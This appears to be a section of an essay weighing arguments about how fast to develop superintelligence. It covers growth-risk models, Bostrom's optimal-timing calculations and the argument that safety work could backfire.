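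The result changes if the danger comes from the transition to a new technology. If each transition carries a fixed risk, people face the same total risk whether they make it this year or next. But if doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, people face four times the risk for half as many years, so the total risk doubles. Racing to superintelligence may well raise the total risk in this way, since developers who hurry have less time to study each system before building the next.

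In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and "may easily be high". They add, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, that faster growth makes transitions riskier when the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Even then, some growth is safer than none if there is any state risk, meaning the risk of staying at a given level of technology, but the safest rate may have an upper limit.

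The newsletter post *AI acceleration* presents Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model as a reason to speed up AI. The model supports that only with further assumptions. It speeds up all technologies together, including vaccines and other protections, whereas a race to superintelligence speeds up one of the most dangerous technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at their own pace while everything else accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero.

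For their more hopeful results, they also assume that governments spend roughly the right amount on safety for their wealth. They acknowledge an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that actual policy is far from this. In 2026 the American president was calling AI risk a hoax while the industry grew rapidly, so wealth had not yet had the effect they describe. They say their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

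The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) model the same trade-off in *The Economics of p(doom)* and reach a more cautious conclusion. They find that someone who weighed the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction would spend heavily on safety, and in some cases would prefer not to build transformative AI.

### Superintelligence for people now alive

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone living today will die within decades unless medicine improves greatly. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

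In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A safe superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, then launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. That limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

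Developers can delay a launch without abandoning it, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait if the risk falls each year. The table gives results from his formula.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 1.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 95% | Wait 31 years | Wait 15 years | Wait 4.8 years |

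Each percentage is a fall relative to the previous year's risk. When the risk is 50 percent, the best launch date is earlier if progress is very slow or very fast than if it is moderate. This is because waiting is pointless when progress is slow, and a long wait is unnecessary when it is fast.

The entry for a 10 percent risk falling by a tenth each year uses the same launch risk as the earlier example. In that example, people who wanted to maximise humanity's chance of survival would wait about 22 years, but under Bostrom's formula the best choice is to launch at once. The formula counts people who die during a delay as a loss. The earlier calculation leaves most of them out, because they die of age and disease, which does not threaten humanity's survival.

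His more detailed models include the learning argument. He expects safety work to be moderately productive before AGI exists, then very productive for weeks or months once researchers can test the finished system and use its abilities, a gain he calls a "safety windfall". He expects progress to slow again after a year or so. In many of these models, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

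The argument depends heavily on the assumption about the windfall. If researchers can't safely study a system once it reaches AGI, they should do more of the waiting earlier. Bostrom's advice to pause is also much harder to follow than his advice to move quickly, because the pause would come when developers had the most to gain by continuing. He thinks the most attractive kind of pause is one in which the leading company uses up its own lead, but he observes that nobody knows who is ahead and that any lead is a few months at most.

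He also finds that valuing later years of life less usually lengthens the wait, unless life after AGI would be much better than life now. People who dislike gambling with their lives should wait longer, while people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and should generally want AGI sooner. But unlike surgery, which a patient can refuse, a superintelligence that kills everyone also kills the young and healthy people who would have preferred to wait.

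The formula also treats a 50 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of half the population. The two are very different for people who care about whether humanity continues. In an introductory note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that he left out the goal of minimising existential risk, and that anyone looking for the best date overall would have to consider it.

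One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would ignore such limits and quote the paper as a general case for acceleration. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and reads Bostrom as mostly favouring it. That reading fits the first half of Bostrom's slogan but not the second. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not support any particular policy.

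### Can safety work make things worse?

In *AI Safety* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that making AI safer might be dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. If you give it to her, she will climb higher before she falls and may die instead of just breaking a few bones.

One argument about AI has four premises. The first is that a serious safety failure, defined as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will happen. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails this way, the worse the expected result. The third is that safety measures raise the level of power AI can be expected to reach before that failure. The fourth is that people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. Together, these imply that people should not make AI safer.

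Good enough safety measures could prevent the failure, an objection that Cappelen and colleagues call Optimism. They reply that such measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and that preventing every disaster takes far more precision than causing one. Even if defences kept pace with the danger on average, a brief lapse could be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill a million. Measures that delayed the failure would save lives, on average, only if they also cut its probability below 1 percent.

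A second objection, Mitigation, is that people can limit the damage when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues answer that some harms are irreversible, and that repairing damage is usually harder than causing it. But they accept that some measures both make failure less likely and limit the damage if it happens, like handholds that make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she does.

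The third and most damaging group of objections, Holism, is that it is a mistake to look only at the first failure. A climber with broken bones stops climbing, but AI developers may carry on after a small disaster and have a larger one later, with worse safety measures than they could have had. An early failure is better overall only if it makes people stop or become more careful. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their reasoning applies again to each later climb, but that reply assumes every climb ends in a fall.

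Cappelen and colleagues also assume that safer AI leads developers to build more powerful AI. That is plausible for a company that releases a model as soon as it passes its tests. But if a government or company could hold AI at a fixed level of power, safety measures would make AI at that level safer without leading to more powerful systems. They suggest that their argument might justify banning some AI research or restricting hardware. It gives no reason to build faster, since the surest way to avoid a disaster caused by very powerful AI is to stop making AI more powerful.

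### Speed, or just a capable developer?

The best argument for speed that doesn't depend on having an enemy is that people are dying now of things a safe superintelligence could prevent. It is most persuasive to people who care mainly about those already alive and who think waiting would not make AI much safer. Someone who cares more about humanity's long-term survival would need evidence that other existential risks are high enough to outweigh the benefit of preparing longer.

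The learning argument requires only that somebody has capable models and enough time to study them. A single developer could meet that need by giving outside researchers access. Defence against cyberattacks likewise requires only one trustworthy developer that has a model slightly ahead of the attackers' and gives defenders time to finish patching. Neither argument is a reason for a second or third company to build its own models, unless the existing developer refuses to share its models or can't be trusted with them.

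The overhang argument could justify hurrying if chips were scarce and early AI did not lead people to make more of them, but developers are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars to end the scarcity. A company that says it releases a new model every few months to learn about safety needs another reason not to spend longer studying the last one, and companies usually say that their competitors won't wait.
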